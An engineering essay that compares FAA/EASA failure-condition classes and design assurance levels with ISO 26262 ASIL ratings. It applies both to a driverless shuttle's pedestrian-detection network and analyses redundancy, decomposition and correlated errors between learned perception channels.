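The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes. The last column of the table gives the development assurance level (DAL) that normally goes with each class on a large aeroplane.

| Class | Aircraft | Passengers and others | Flight crew | Highest probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect | Inconvenience | No effect | No limit | E |
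| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Discomfort | Slightly more work | $10^{-3}$ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins | Distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins | A small number of serious or fatal injuries | Too much work to perform reliably | $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Catastrophic | Usually lost | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation | $10^{-9}$ | A |

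The probabilities are orders of magnitude, because data on component failures are seldom precise. A calculated result is acceptable up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic condition, and up to twice the limit for a major one. Minor conditions need no calculation. A catastrophic condition with a calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ must still meet the rule against single failures, and the calculation is not enough if experience shows that the condition can happen.

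Applicants can take little credit for a situation being rare. They usually have to assume a probability of 1 for any condition that the aircraft is designed to handle, such as landing in fog. They can use a lower figure if they have statistically valid data, and for a system that detects fires in the cargo hold, they can take the rarity of fires into account. This credit applies only to the probability calculation, so the severity class and the DAL stay the same.

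The FAA does not think it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so an applicant can take either full credit for the crew's response or none. The applicant may assume that the crew will respond correctly if they can recognise the failure and dealing with it does not overload them. Otherwise, the applicant has to change the task or the system.

### The ISO 26262 scale

The severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) classes in the table below follow *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026).

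| Class | Severity of the harm | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
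| 4 | | High probability | |

Guidance in ISO 26262 gives rough figures for exposure (E) and controllability (C). A situation is E2 if it takes up less than 1% of operating time, E3 between 1% and 10%, and E4 above that. An event is C1 if at least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% would, and C3 if fewer would. Fatal injuries are rated S3 for severity.

The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL):

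| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Adding the three class numbers gives the same rating as the table. A sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Any lower sum means QM, as does any event with S0 or C0. The rule works because neighbouring classes of exposure and of controllability differ by roughly a factor of ten, so adding class numbers is a crude way of multiplying probabilities.

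Abbaspour and colleagues give some typical ASIL ratings for cars with drivers. Unintended airbag deployment and some kinds of self-steering are ASIL D, and some kinds of unintended braking are ASIL C. Failures of brake lights or of front and rear cameras are ASIL B, and the loss of both rear lights is ASIL A.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) uses the first edition's methods for handling software errors to show how the required work grows with the ASIL. The standard highly recommends graceful degradation, in which a system keeps part of its function after an error, at ASIL C and D, but highly recommends independent parallel channels only at ASIL D.

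### Rating the missed pedestrian

In the worksheet's most serious row, the shuttle's network misses a person on a crossing and the shuttle does not brake. On the ISO 26262 scale, the severity is S3 because a pedestrian hit at 30 km/h can die. The exposure is E4 because people cross in front of a town-centre shuttle all day. The controllability is C3 because nobody on board can drive and only the pedestrian is left to prevent the collision. The three ratings add up to 10, which is ASIL D.

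With an attentive driver on board, the same event might be rated C2, giving ASIL C, or even C1, giving ASIL B. Removing the driver therefore raises the requirement by one or two levels, even though the camera and the network stay the same. Abbaspour and colleagues expect the same shift in cars generally as automation increases. Salay and colleagues point out that drivers who rely on automation can lose skill and become less able to step in, so even with a driver on board, a controllability class measured on people who steer for themselves may be too optimistic.

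C3 should be the default for a driverless vehicle, and credit for other road users' reactions should depend on trials with real people. If a team argues for C2 because most pedestrians would jump out of the way, the FAA's conditions for crediting the crew are a reasonable standard to apply. Under those conditions, the applicant has to show that a warning exists, that people will recognise it, and that they can respond in time. A pedestrian 8 m ahead of a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h has about one second to react, may be looking at a phone, and has had no training.

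The aerospace rating is harder to settle. The FAA defines "multiple fatalities" as two or more, so a failure that kills one pedestrian is hazardous rather than catastrophic. Its limit is $10^{-7}$ per hour, and the function gets DAL B. If the failure kills a parent and child crossing together, it is catastrophic, the limit drops to $10^{-9}$ per hour, and the function gets DAL A. An analyst looking for the worst credible effect would probably assume two people, but it is odd that one more pedestrian changes the target a hundredfold.

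The difficulty is that the scale was made for aircraft, where most of the people at risk are on board. The FAA asks applicants to consider people outside the aircraft too, but its examples are mechanics and ground crew working beside it, so it is not obvious where a passer-by fits on the scale.

In *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Proposed MoC Light-UAS 2510-01 SAIL V and VI*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) answers 106 comments on its draft guidance for high-risk drones. Although these drones carry nobody, EASA presumes that losing control of one, even inside its approved airspace, will kill at least one person unless something reduces the risk, and it treats the loss as catastrophic by default. One commenter objected that losing control doesn't necessarily kill anyone, since a drone may come down on a closed site. EASA kept the presumption but added a scenario that applicants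 may treat as less than catastrophic.

The shuttle's makers could follow this precedent and treat one death outside the vehicle as catastrophic. That would rule out designs in which a single failure can cause such a death, which seems right for a vehicle that drives among pedestrians all day. It would also match ISO 26262, where one death is enough for the top severity class. But neither scale would then distinguish one death from thirty, so a worksheet that also covers a full bus on a bridge needs a separate column for the number of people at risk.

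Much of the difference between minor, major and hazardous conditions in the aerospace table lies in the crew's workload, so the makers also need to decide how to handle the crew column. They can remove it, or apply it to a remote operator if one supervises the shuttle, but they should not treat a blank column as "no effect".

### How narrow situations lower an ASIL

Exposure depends on how the team describes the situation, and a more detailed description almost always makes the situation rarer. Suppose that somebody is in the shuttle's path for 12% of its operating time. Treated as one situation, this is E4 and the missed pedestrian is ASIL D. The team then decides to divide it by light and weather:

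| Situation | Share of operating time | Exposure | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the path, any conditions | 12% | E4 | D |
| Dry daylight | 7% | E3 | C |
| Street lighting | 3% | E3 | C |
| Light rain | 1.5% | E3 | C |
| Low sun | 0.5% | E2 | B |

The shuttle no longer has an ASIL D requirement, although it is as dangerous as before. ISO 26262 prohibits a team from choosing a level of detail that inappropriately lowers the ASIL, but it leaves the team to judge what is inappropriate.

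Machine learning makes it more tempting to divide situations this way because a network's performance does differ between daylight and low sun, and the worksheet has a column for such triggers. This becomes a problem when the trigger also determines the exposure class. A camera breaks down regardless of whether anyone is on the crossing, so it makes sense to multiply the chance of a breakdown by the chance that someone is there. Low sun, however, causes the network to miss the person. If the team lowers the exposure rating because low sun is rare, and then quotes a low average miss rate because few of the test images contain low sun, it has counted the same rarity twice.

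A safer rule is to base exposure on how often the function has to work, which here means how often anyone is in the path, and to leave the triggers out. Aerospace practice supports this, since it normally assigns a probability of 1 to the conditions that a design has to cover. The rule is conservative and will sometimes result in ASIL D for a combination that hardly ever occurs. The makers can still claim credit for that rarity, but only once, in the probability calculation, and with data from the route.

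The FAA has a related rule for risks that exist only in part of a flight. The applicant has to divide the probability of failure per flight by one hour, rather than by the average flight length. Suppose an automatic landing function has a $4 \times 10^{-9}$ chance of a catastrophic failure at each landing, and the average flight lasts five hours. Averaged over the flight, the rate would be $0.8 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, which is within the limit. Under the FAA's rule, it is $4 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, which exceeds the limit even with the factor of three. The same rule would prevent the shuttle's makers from averaging poor results at dusk with thousands of hours on an empty road.

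### Where the aviation targets come from

The figure of $10^{-9}$ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They also assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share. If $r$ is the accident rate, $f$ the share due to systems and $n$ the number of conditions, the limit for each condition is

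$$q = \frac{r f}{n} = \frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

The same formula gives different limits for other aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), which remains active, gives a fatal accident rate of about $10^{-4}$ per flight hour for light single-engine aeroplanes in poor visibility. Systems again account for about a tenth of these accidents. These simpler aircraft have only about ten potentially catastrophic conditions, so the limit for each is $10^{-4} \times 0.1 / 10 = 10^{-6}$ per flight hour, a thousand times higher than for an airliner.

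EASA grades its targets similarly in the first issue of its special condition for small vertical take-off aircraft. An aircraft in the "enhanced" category must be able to continue to a safe landing after a failure, while one in the "basic" category only has to be able to make a controlled emergency landing. The table gives both authorities' limits for catastrophic failures.

| Aircraft | Limit per flight hour | DAL of the main system or function |
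|---|---|---|
| Single piston engine, up to 6,000 lb (2.7 t) | $10^{-6}$ | C |
| Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | $10^{-7}$ | C |
| Small aeroplane over 6,000 lb | $10^{-8}$ | B |
| Commuter aeroplane | $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Vertical take-off, basic, 0 to 1 passenger | $10^{-7}$ | C |
| Vertical take-off, basic, 2 to 6 passengers | $10^{-8}$ | B |
| Vertical take-off, basic, 7 to 9 passengers | $10^{-9}$ | A |
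| Vertical take-off, enhanced | $10^{-9}$ | A |

EASA's figures apply only to aircraft with a flight crew on board. For the top class of high-risk drones, EASA proposed a limit of $10^{-8}$ for catastrophic failures. Several commenters called this arbitrary and too strict compared with crewed aviation. EASA replied that the limit follows from the overall target for drone operations, which is fewer than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours (EASA, 2025).

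The drone rules also offer a way to credit exposure that avoids the problems of the E classes. According to one commenter on the EASA draft, it would take about 1,000 losses of control to kill one person in the third of the six drone assurance classes, but only about 10 in the fifth. Under a limit of $10^{-6}$ deaths per hour, a drone in the third class could lose control once in 1,000 hours, and a drone in the fifth only once in 100,000. The credit depends on where the drone flies and who is underneath, which an authority can check on a map.

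The shuttle's makers could build their own target in the same way. Under the drone limit, a fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, could kill three people a year, which few towns would accept. If the makers chose a tenth of the drone limit, $10^{-7}$ deaths per operating hour, and counted ten failure conditions that could kill someone outside the vehicle, each condition, including the missed pedestrian, would get a limit of $10^{-8}$ per hour. These inputs are invented, and a town might insist on stricter ones. But people could examine and dispute how this target was derived, whereas a borrowed target of $10^{-9}$ would depend on assumptions about Concorde.

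### What ISO 26262's hardware target counts

By coincidence, ISO 26262 also uses the figure of $10^{-8}$ per hour. It is the standard's target for random hardware failures that violate an ASIL D safety goal. Two further targets say how much of the hardware's failure rate the safeguards must cover:

| ASIL | Hardware failures that violate the goal, per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
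|---|---|---|---|
| B (recommended) | below $10^{-7}$ | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | below $10^{-7}$ | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | below $10^{-8}$ | at least 99% | at least 90% |

Let $\lambda$ be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware. Some of these failures, $\lambda_s$, violate the safety goal immediately because no safeguard catches them. Others, $\lambda_l$, do no harm at first but stay hidden until a second failure makes them dangerous. The two metrics are

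$$\text{single-point} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{latent} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_l}{\lambda - \lambda_s}$$

If a camera and its computer have a total failure rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour and the safeguards cover 99% of failures, the uncovered failures occur at a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour, which equals the ASIL D target. At the same coverage, a more complex computer with a total rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour would have an uncovered rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, five times the target. Engineers therefore have to check both the total failure rate and the coverage.

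Aviation's $10^{-9}$ and ISO 26262's $10^{-8}$ limit different things, so the tenfold difference between them does not measure their relative strictness. The aviation figure applies to a failure condition of the whole aircraft, and the applicant adds up every combination of failures in any system that could produce it. The ISO 26262 figure applies to one safety goal of one item, and a car has many items. The aviation figure also limits an outcome that kills people, whereas a violated safety goal may hurt nobody because the road may be empty or the driver may react. The team already accounted for both possibilities when it chose the ASIL.

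The rules for single and hidden failures also differ. An ASIL D design may contain single failures that directly violate the safety goal if they are rare enough and coverage is high enough. Aviation does not allow a single failure to have a catastrophic result, however rare the failure is. For hidden failures, the FAA considers how long they can stay hidden rather than coverage. One accepted approach limits the failure rate multiplied by that time to 1/1000. A monitor that fails at $10^{-5}$ per hour must therefore be checked every 100 hours. If the channel it monitors fails at $10^{-6}$ per hour, the combined rate is about $10^{-9}$ per hour.

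Neither figure covers a network that misses a pedestrian while the hardware is working correctly. A team could therefore meet the ASIL D hardware target with a reliable computer running a network that misses one person in a hundred. EASA says its guidance for high-risk drones is not enough to show that a machine-learned part meets its safety objectives, though applicants can use it to show that such a part does not affect safety. The shuttle's own limit of $10^{-8}$ is meant to include missed pedestrians, but converting it into a permitted miss rate takes a separate calculation.

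Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone can make the error rate acceptable at a high ASIL. They recommend fault tolerance instead, such as using several pedestrian recognisers built on different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them reveals an error.

### From rates to events per year

A fleet's expected number of events per year is the hourly rate times the number of vehicles times the hours each one operates per year. In the table, every vehicle exactly meets its limit for a single failure condition or safety goal.

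| Fleet | Hours per year | At $10^{-9}$ | At $10^{-8}$ | At $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 airliners or shuttles, 3,000 hours each | 3 million | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 1 million cars, 300 hours each | 300 million | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |

For the airliners, a limit of $10^{-9}$ means 0.09 expected events over 30 years, or roughly a 9% chance that the condition ever occurs in the fleet. This is close to the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a condition that nobody expects to see in the life of all aeroplanes of one type. With 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would have a catastrophe about every three years. The FAA stresses that its figures are not accident-rate goals and says that safety in service has been acceptable.

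A million cars run a hundred times as many hours as the airliners. At $10^{-9}$, a single condition would be expected to occur about once every three years. At the ASIL D hardware target, three violations of a single safety goal would be expected every year, though not all would injure anyone. A car manufacturer that wants to claim "never in the life of the fleet", as an aircraft maker can, would need a far stricter figure. A town that buys ten shuttles would expect very few such events even from a mediocre design. Limits per hour protect individual passengers and pedestrians fairly evenly, but they do not limit the total harm as a fleet grows. Makers should therefore state the largest fleet their target is meant to cover, and revisit the target if sales exceed it.

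### Why conversion tables mislead

Engineers who buy parts from another industry often look for a table that converts that industry's safety levels into their own. Such tables usually include the safety integrity level (SIL) of IEC 61508, the general standard on which ISO 26262 is based. A SIL expresses how much a safety function has to reduce a risk, on a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. For functions that operate continuously, SIL 3 allows between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$.

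The two obvious ways to convert between DAL, SIL and ASIL give different results. Matching the top level of each scale puts DAL A, SIL 4 and ASIL D in the same row. Matching failure rates puts the ASIL D hardware target on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and many engineers pair ASIL D with SIL 3. DAL can't be matched by failure rate because it has none of its own.

Even within aviation, the same DAL can correspond to different severities of failure and different probability limits. DAL C applies to a major failure condition on an airliner, where the limit is $10^{-5}$, but to a catastrophic one on a light single-engine aeroplane, where the limit is $10^{-6}$.

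The two industries' ratings for the missed pedestrian do not match. With one person on the crossing and the FAA's definitions unadjusted, the hazard is DAL B. A table that pairs the two scales from the highest level down would convert that to ASIL C, but the actual ISO 26262 rating is ASIL D, which the table would convert to DAL A. With an attentive driver on board, the ASIL falls to C or B. The DAL might fall further, or not at all, depending on whether the FAA accepted that the driver could react.

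In practice, converting between ASILs and DALs is dangerous when makers buy components. Suppose the shuttle's makers buy a front camera developed to ASIL B for ordinary cars, and a conversion table lists ASIL B as roughly equivalent to DAL C. The supplier chose ASIL B because a driver would be watching the road. Without a driver the requirement is ASIL D, but the table doesn't show that the rating assumed one. The makers would do better to ask the supplier for the S, E and C ratings with their reasons, the hazards considered, and a list of the design and test work actually done. They can then compare this work with the aerospace requirements item by item and fill the gaps. Giving two independent channels lower levels than the whole function is a separate question, and each industry has its own rules for it.

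### Hazards behind a QM rating

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that some engineers take a QM rating to mean that a part cannot cause serious harm. They consider this a dangerous error for perception software built on machine learning.

The researchers' example is a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways as long as they keep watching the road. Perception software checks that the car is on a motorway. In the hazard scenario, the car is on a similar road nearby, but the software mistakenly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), they rate unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and give a rating of QM.

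ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that occur without faults, still covers the same event. As Abbaspour and colleagues apply it, any hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs an assessment of the remaining risk, even if its exposure is low. The standard sets no universal limit for that risk. Developers start from a principle, such as that the new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces, that its benefits must outweigh any new risks, or that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. They then turn the principle into measurable test targets.

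The logic holds, but it is a criticism of careless readers of ISO 26262 rather than of the standard, whose stated scope never included functions that are free of faults but inadequate. The example is weaker. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit. The QM rating is also borderline, since raising exposure by one class or controllability to C3 would make the event ASIL A. C3 is plausible for a driver who has let go of the wheel because the car offered to steer. A sceptic could conclude that the HARA was too lenient rather than that a correctly rated QM part is dangerous.

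A better argument for their conclusion comes from the failure rates. The S, E and C classes do not include how often the malfunction itself occurs. That does little harm when the malfunction is a hardware fault. Suppose that a fault causes the false activation once in a million hours. At the upper limits for E2 and C2, the situation takes up 1% of driving time and 10% of drivers fail to avoid the harm, so the rate of harm is

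$$10^{-6} \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

Abbaspour and colleagues propose requiring that the perception software make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The same calculation then gives $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$ per hour, 100,000 times the earlier result, for an event with the same QM rating.

At 100 km/h, $10^{-4}$ per hour is one event per million kilometres, which is the acceptance limit the researchers use as an illustration. For a million cars that each drive 10,000 km a year, it would permit 10,000 events annually. Some would involve only hands-off driving on the wrong road, but the total is hard to call negligible. The calculation may also underestimate the rate, because it assumes that false classifications are spread evenly over all roads. They are more likely on roads beside motorways, where a position error of a few metres can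 cause one. If they all happened there, the factor of 0.01 would no longer apply and the rate would be a hundred times higher.

The proposed requirements need more work before anyone adopts them. One sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications and a maximum of one error in ten hours. Another has the software update its confidence score at least five times a second, or 18,000 times an hour. If each update counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 180 errors an hour, so the accuracy minimum and the error limit cannot measure the same thing.

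The shuttle's worksheet has a similar row, for hard braking at a poster. If the team considers only a cyclist close behind, it might choose S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. Standing passengers are on board for much of the day, so their exposure is E4 and the event is ASIL B. The poster stays in place and the route is fixed, so the shuttle may brake for it on every lap in the same light, several times an hour. Neither rating accounts for this repetition. Each row with a trigger other than a fault therefore needs another column for how often the wrong output occurs, and the team should fill it in for QM rows too.

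## Sharing safety requirements among redundant channels

Because the shuttle's camera network could miss a pedestrian, it must be developed to ASIL D, and to DAL A if its makers treat one death outside the vehicle as catastrophic. Few engineers would promise to develop a neural network to either level. Both methods let developers work less rigorously on each of two channels than they would on a single channel, provided that either channel can prevent the accident alone and no single cause can make both fail.

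Suppose the shuttle's makers add a radar-based brake. The radar measures the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead. A short conventional program brakes if anything solid in the path is closer than the stopping distance, which is about 13 m at 30 km/h. The program does not distinguish a person from a litter bin. Either channel can stop the shuttle by itself.

### How each method splits a requirement

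The aerospace rules in ARP4754 start from the functional failure set. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a set of slides from an FAA conference, defines it as a single member, or a specific group of members, whose random failure or systematic error leads to a top-level failure condition. A member can be a function or a piece of hardware or software. If the set has only one member, that member gets the full DAL. If it has several independent members, the developers choose between two options:

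| Failure condition | Single member | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One member at A, the others at least C | Two members at B, the others at least C |
| Hazardous | B | One member at B, the others at least D | Two members at C, the others at least D |
| Major | C | One member at C, no fixed minimum for the others | Two members at D, no fixed minimum for the others |

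Every member must also meet the level that its own errors would require if they occurred alone. The rule still applies when a channel is split again, so a catastrophic condition always needs at least one member at level A or two at level B.

The members have to be independent in two ways. Functional independence means they work to different requirements, so one mistaken requirement cannot affect both. Item development independence means their hardware and software have different designs. Two teams that separately write software for the same requirement achieve only item development independence. They may lower the levels of the two items, but not the level of the function.

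ISO 26262 calls its version ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can be split into two redundant requirements rated C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Developers keep the original level in brackets, as in "ASIL B(D)". If QM counts as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to the original level. The standard allows repeated decomposition, so four independent ASIL A channels could in principle carry an ASIL D requirement. The aerospace rule has no equivalent to repeated decomposition, because it always requires one channel at aerospace level A or two at level B.

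Each of the two requirements must achieve the safety goal by itself. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both requirements inherit the original ASIL if the channels are not sufficiently independent. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, stresses that the method concerns systematic failures and reports that practitioners do not always apply it as intended. Decomposition does not relax the target for random hardware failures, so the shuttle's hardware must still meet the ASIL D target whichever split its makers choose.

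### Applying both to the shuttle

The shuttle hits the pedestrian only if both channels fail, so the functional failure set has two members. Under the aerospace rules, the makers can develop the radar brake to DAL A and the network to DAL C, or both to DAL B. Under ISO 26262, the most tempting split is ASIL D for the radar brake and QM for the network, because it seems to spare the makers the hardest work.

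This plan does not account for unwanted braking, which either channel can cause alone. For that hazard, each channel is a set with one member. The team rated hard braking ASIL B once it counted the standing passengers. An aerospace analyst would probably classify a serious injury to a passenger as hazardous, which means DAL B. Both channels therefore need at least ASIL B and DAL B, whatever the makers decide about missed pedestrians, unless they limit how hard the network may brake. Since the network has to reach level B anyway, the even split costs least under both methods. ASIL B and DAL B share a letter only by coincidence and require different work. Draft aviation guidance also caps the DAL of learned items, which may rule out the even split.

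The runway-alignment design shows how voting changes the functional failure sets. If the flight management system follows any two units that agree, two wrong units can steer the aircraft off the runway. Each pair is then one of these sets, and all three units need at least DAL B. The function stays at DAL A because all three units have the same requirement. If the units run copies of one trained network, they count as a single member, so the requirement cannot be split among them.

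None of these splits limits how often the network may miss a person in an ordinary image, so Abbaspour and colleagues' warning about QM parts applies directly to the split into D and QM.

### Searching for common causes

Aerospace engineers check for links between failures using common-cause analysis, which has three parts. In zonal safety analysis, they go through the vehicle compartment by compartment. In particular risks analysis, they follow one outside event at a time through everything it could hit. In common mode analysis, they look for shared mistakes wherever the fault tree needs two failures to coincide. According to *ARP4761A Introduction*, a guide by the training company AFuzion, the findings become additional safety requirements, which developers trace to the implementation and tests.

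The ISO 26262 counterpart, dependent failure analysis, begins with pairs of elements and their connections. It distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail. Independent elements must be free of both. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* quotes the standard's definition of interference as a cascading failure from an element with a lower ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL. The table applies both analyses to invented weaknesses of the shuttle.

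| Weakness | Effect on both channels | Aerospace analysis | ISO 26262 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both computers sit under one seat | A leak soaks them | Zonal safety | Common cause, environment |
| Both sensors sit in the front panel | A minor collision tilts them | Particular risks | Common cause, environment |
| Both use one wheel-speed signal | They underestimate the stopping distance | Common mode | Common cause, shared input |
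| The network's computer floods the data bus | The radar's brake command arrives late | Common mode | Cascading failure |

The aerospace analyses are stronger on physical layout, because they require someone to look at the installation, while ISO 26262 is more explicit about software that shares a processor or a bus. The shuttle's team should use both approaches and pay particular attention to calibration and timing. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a calibration fault can shift the positions that several sensors report while each sensor still appears healthy. Frozen or late camera frames corrupt the data before the vehicle combines it.

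### What learned channels can share

Two networks can run on separate computers, in separate compartments, with separate power supplies, and still fail together because of how they were trained. Neither analysis includes questions about this cause of failure, and both need them.

Training data is the obvious link between channels. If two suppliers both bought recordings made in summer, neither network's training data includes many people in winter coats. Labels are easier to overlook. If both suppliers used a labelling company that told its staff to skip anyone more than half hidden, both networks were trained to ignore such people, even if the images were different. Pretrained weights are a third link, because developers often start from a public network trained on general images. Two competing suppliers may have started from the same file without knowing it. The team should therefore record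 where each channel's data, labelling instructions and starting weights came from, as it would record a shared compiler.

Hard scenes are more difficult to deal with, because the channels need no common history to fail in them. Suppose 1% of people step out in conditions so bad that each channel misses 10% of them, and both channels detect everyone else. Each channel then misses one person in 1,000. Even if the two err independently within the hard scenes, both miss

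$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$$

of all people, or 100 in a million. Multiplying the two average miss rates would have predicted one in a million.

Software engineers met this problem long before neural networks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. Diversity helped in both experiments, but the failures were still far from independent.

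*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera-based detectors with three that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Largely the same factors, such as distance and apparent size, made pedestrians hard for all three camera detectors to find. The lidar detectors differed more from one another. Different types of sensor can still share a weakness. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that radar and lidar software can both have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background. The shuttle's radar brake might therefore have difficulty detecting a person standing still on the crossing.

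### How often separately trained networks fail together

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the correlation between the errors of two networks. A correlation of 0 means that an error by one network gives no information about whether the other errs, and 1 means that both err on exactly the same images. The experiments used small networks and two sets of small images, one of handwritten letters and one of animals and vehicles.

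When the two networks had the same training images, architecture and initialization method, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for the photographs. When all three differed, it fell only to 0.58 and 0.65. Nearly all of that drop came from using separate training images.

High-confidence errors are the most worrying. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by the two networks' confidence. The correlation was at least 0.99 in the most confident group, whatever the developers had varied, and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least confident group. When both networks are highly confident and one is wrong, the other is almost always wrong too. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the test labels, but a system that relies on agreement between confident networks would not detect the rest.

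The researchers also tried to make the networks differ by penalising them during training for making the same errors. A strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from about 91% to 72%. Giving the networks different views worked better. Five networks that each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25.

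These were toy tasks, but more recent tests on driving scenes also found shared errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran well-known object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. They report the share of objects on which both detectors in a pair are wrong and the share on which at least one is. Adding these shares gives the sum of the two detectors' error rates, $s$. If the detectors erred independently, both would be wrong on at most about $(s/2)^2$ of objects.

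| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Upper limit if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, from one family | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD, the best pair | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Five detectors of different designs were all wrong on 4.4% of objects, and no voting rule can correct those errors. A majority vote of the five was also less accurate than the best detector alone, scoring 0.559 against 0.588 on the usual accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1. When one detector design was used with five cameras set 30 cm apart, the shared error rate was 9.7%, so small changes in viewpoint reduced shared errors less than changes in design did.

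Misses are less correlated when the channels use different kinds of sensor. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector over 187,544 labelled objects from real drives. Within 10 m of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector 15.6%. Both missed the same 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.16. For pedestrians at all distances, both missed 37.1%, compared with an expected 29.4%, a correlation of about 0.31. Part of the higher correlation must come from distance, since faraway people are hard for either sensor to detect. The miss rates themselves are of little use for assessing a shuttle that needs to see 13 m ahead, but the comparison suggests that the radar is a better redundant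 channel for the camera network than a second camera network would be.

### What a small common share does to the result

Take three channels that vote, each wrong once in 1,000 demands. A demand is an occasion on which the channel has to get the answer right, such as a person stepping into the path. With $p = 10^{-3}$ and independent errors, the probability that at least two are wrong together is

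$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about 3 in a million. Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's errors is common to all three. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. The probability becomes

$$\beta p + 3\left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

With 5% common errors, the first term is $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and the second is $0.27 \times 10^{-5}$. Their sum is about 5 in 100,000, nearly 18 times the figure for independent channels.

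| Share of errors in common | Two or more channels wrong, per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 5% | 53 |
| 25% | 252 |
| 58% | 581 |

A fourth channel would hardly help, because it reduces only the second term. For two channels, Gottschalk and colleagues derive almost the same formula, $\rho p + p^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The last two rows therefore correspond roughly to the correlations they measured for digits seen from different angles and for separately trained letter networks. Those networks misclassified at least a tenth of images, so the correlations may not apply to channels that err once in 1,000. They could be higher for such channels if the remaining errors occur mostly in hard scenes.

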